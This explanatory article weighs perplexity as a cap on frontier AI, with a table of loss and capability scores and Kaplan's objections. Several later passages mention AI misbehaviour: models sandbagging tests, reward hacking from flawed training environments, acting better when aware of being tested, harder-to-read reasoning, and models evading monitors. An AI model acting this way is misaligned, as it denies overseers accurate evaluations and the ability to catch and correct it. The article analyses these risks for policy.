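| OpenAI: GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI: o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI: o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI: GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic: Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
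| Anthropic: Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic: unreleased, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic: unreleased, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Anthropic: unreleased, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies' losses aren't comparable. If they were, every Claude model in the table would be far past the range that worries Pachocki. Davidmanheim attributes the gap to Anthropic splitting text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. If a developer split each of the four words about the bakery into two tokens, and the model still stored the sentence in 8 bits, its perplexity would fall from 4 to 2 even though it predicted the sentence no better. OpenAI also measures its loss on its own code, which presumably no competitor can use.

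Regulators could solve the first problem by measuring uncertainty per character of text instead of per token. The second is harder to solve because all the companies would have to use the same text, and it would have to stay secret. A model that had seen the text in training would predict it unusually well. An independent body could hold the text and run the test, but it would need access to the version of each model from before reinforcement learning, which companies seldom give anyone.

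### What the loss leaves out

Kaplan accepts that loss is an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. One is that loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, yet o3 scored 22 points higher. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, makes the same comparison and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

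This omission is especially serious if general autonomous competence is the core hazard. Pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge, and reinforcement learning teaches it to use that knowledge over many steps, check its work and try again when something fails. These skills turn a chatbot into an agent. A cap on perplexity would therefore limit what an agent knows but leave much of its ability to act on that knowledge unregulated.

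The figures also partly support Pachocki. Among Anthropic's seven 2026 models in the table, lower loss goes with a higher score for all but the unreleased August model. Loss seems to track large changes in ability well, but not small differences. But the developers of those models were free to improve pretraining and reinforcement learning together. The relationship could stop holding if a law or agreement restricted only one of them.

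In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue under such a restriction. Among reasoning models with published weights, the capability score at a fixed perplexity rose about 52 percent as fast as the score of the best such models. If the same held for the leading companies, a perfect cap would make a year's progress take at most about two years. Given the uncertainty in the estimate, that upper limit could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 2.9 years. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to those companies, especially if a cap gives them a new reason to improve their other methods.

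Halving the pace could still greatly help people who need two years to prepare safeguards, but it would not keep general competence below a fixed level.

### Gaming the measure

Kaplan's second objection is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become unreliable once people make it a target. Developers normally make smaller adjustments to the model toward the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. A company near the limit could change this schedule and report a higher loss without harming the final product after reinforcement learning. It could also train on a different objective, or let the evaluator's text differ in format from the model's training text.

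This would lose a company almost no sales, because no customer buys a model for its pretraining loss. Kaplan prefers a score for the finished model, since a company could lower that only by selling a worse product or by cheating, which auditors might catch. This is a good argument for products, but it is weaker for internal models, which a company can use for AI research without selling them. A capable model could also underperform on purpose during the test.

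Computing power is harder to disguise in this way because machines and electricity leave records, but the developments McCandlish describes make it a less informative measure every year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures, and quotes an observer who considers perplexity better than compute alone because so much recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently.

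### A shift toward reinforcement learning

Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining might make AI more dangerous. Companies would take a smaller base model and apply far more reinforcement learning to it. They could also move ordinary text prediction into the second stage, where it wouldn't count toward the limit. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and one badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores at the expense of what its developers intended. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), the company has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

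Kaplan supports this with misalignment scores for four recent models, where lower is better. Claude Haiku 5.5, which has the weakest base model, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, and Opus 5.5 scored 2.79. Fable 5.2, which has the strongest, scored 2.67, about 16 percent lower than Haiku 5.5. He thinks smarter base models generalize better from alignment training.

Four models from one company are weak evidence, and Kaplan calls the result preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may be the only reason it behaved better. The comparison also doesn't test his prediction directly, which would require giving one base model increasing amounts of reinforcement learning.

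OpenAI has reason to worry about stronger base models because a model with lower loss can do more without writing out its reasoning, which companies rely on heavily to catch misbehavior. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning became somewhat harder to read. Kaplan accepts the concern but expects the models that monitor other models to improve too, and thinks unrestrained reinforcement learning is the greater danger.

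A narrower test could settle part of this disagreement. If the fear is that people will lose the ability to monitor a model, evaluators can ask the model to do something forbidden and measure how often the monitors miss it. This result would be more relevant to the danger than the model's skill at predicting text. The test would also stop fewer harmless systems, since a very knowledgeable model could pass as long as people could still see what it was doing. But a capable model might hide its ability to evade monitors, while it is unlikely to have much influence over its pretraining loss.

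### From one number to several

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three other kinds of evidence: the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is accelerating AI research, including how far people remain involved. OpenAI's Pachocki also proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so the companies mostly disagree about how much weight to give perplexity.

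Using several measures answers the objection that one number misses too much, but someone must then decide what to do when the measures conflict. GPT-4.5 would have ranked above o3 on pretraining loss and below it on the capability score. If a model had to stay under every limit, the rule would stop both models sooner. If a panel could weigh the evidence instead, companies would argue about each case with more information than the panel has. The capability index would also change over time, because evaluators have to replace its benchmarks as models master them.

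Evaluators' access to models may matter more than the exact score chosen as a cap. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with much the same access as employees, who could test a model before its release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also suggested waiting a few days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. Checking compliance with that rule requires only a date and a record of who used the model. The rule also applies whether the model scores 176 or 186, and the developer loses a few days' work if the model turns out to be harmless.
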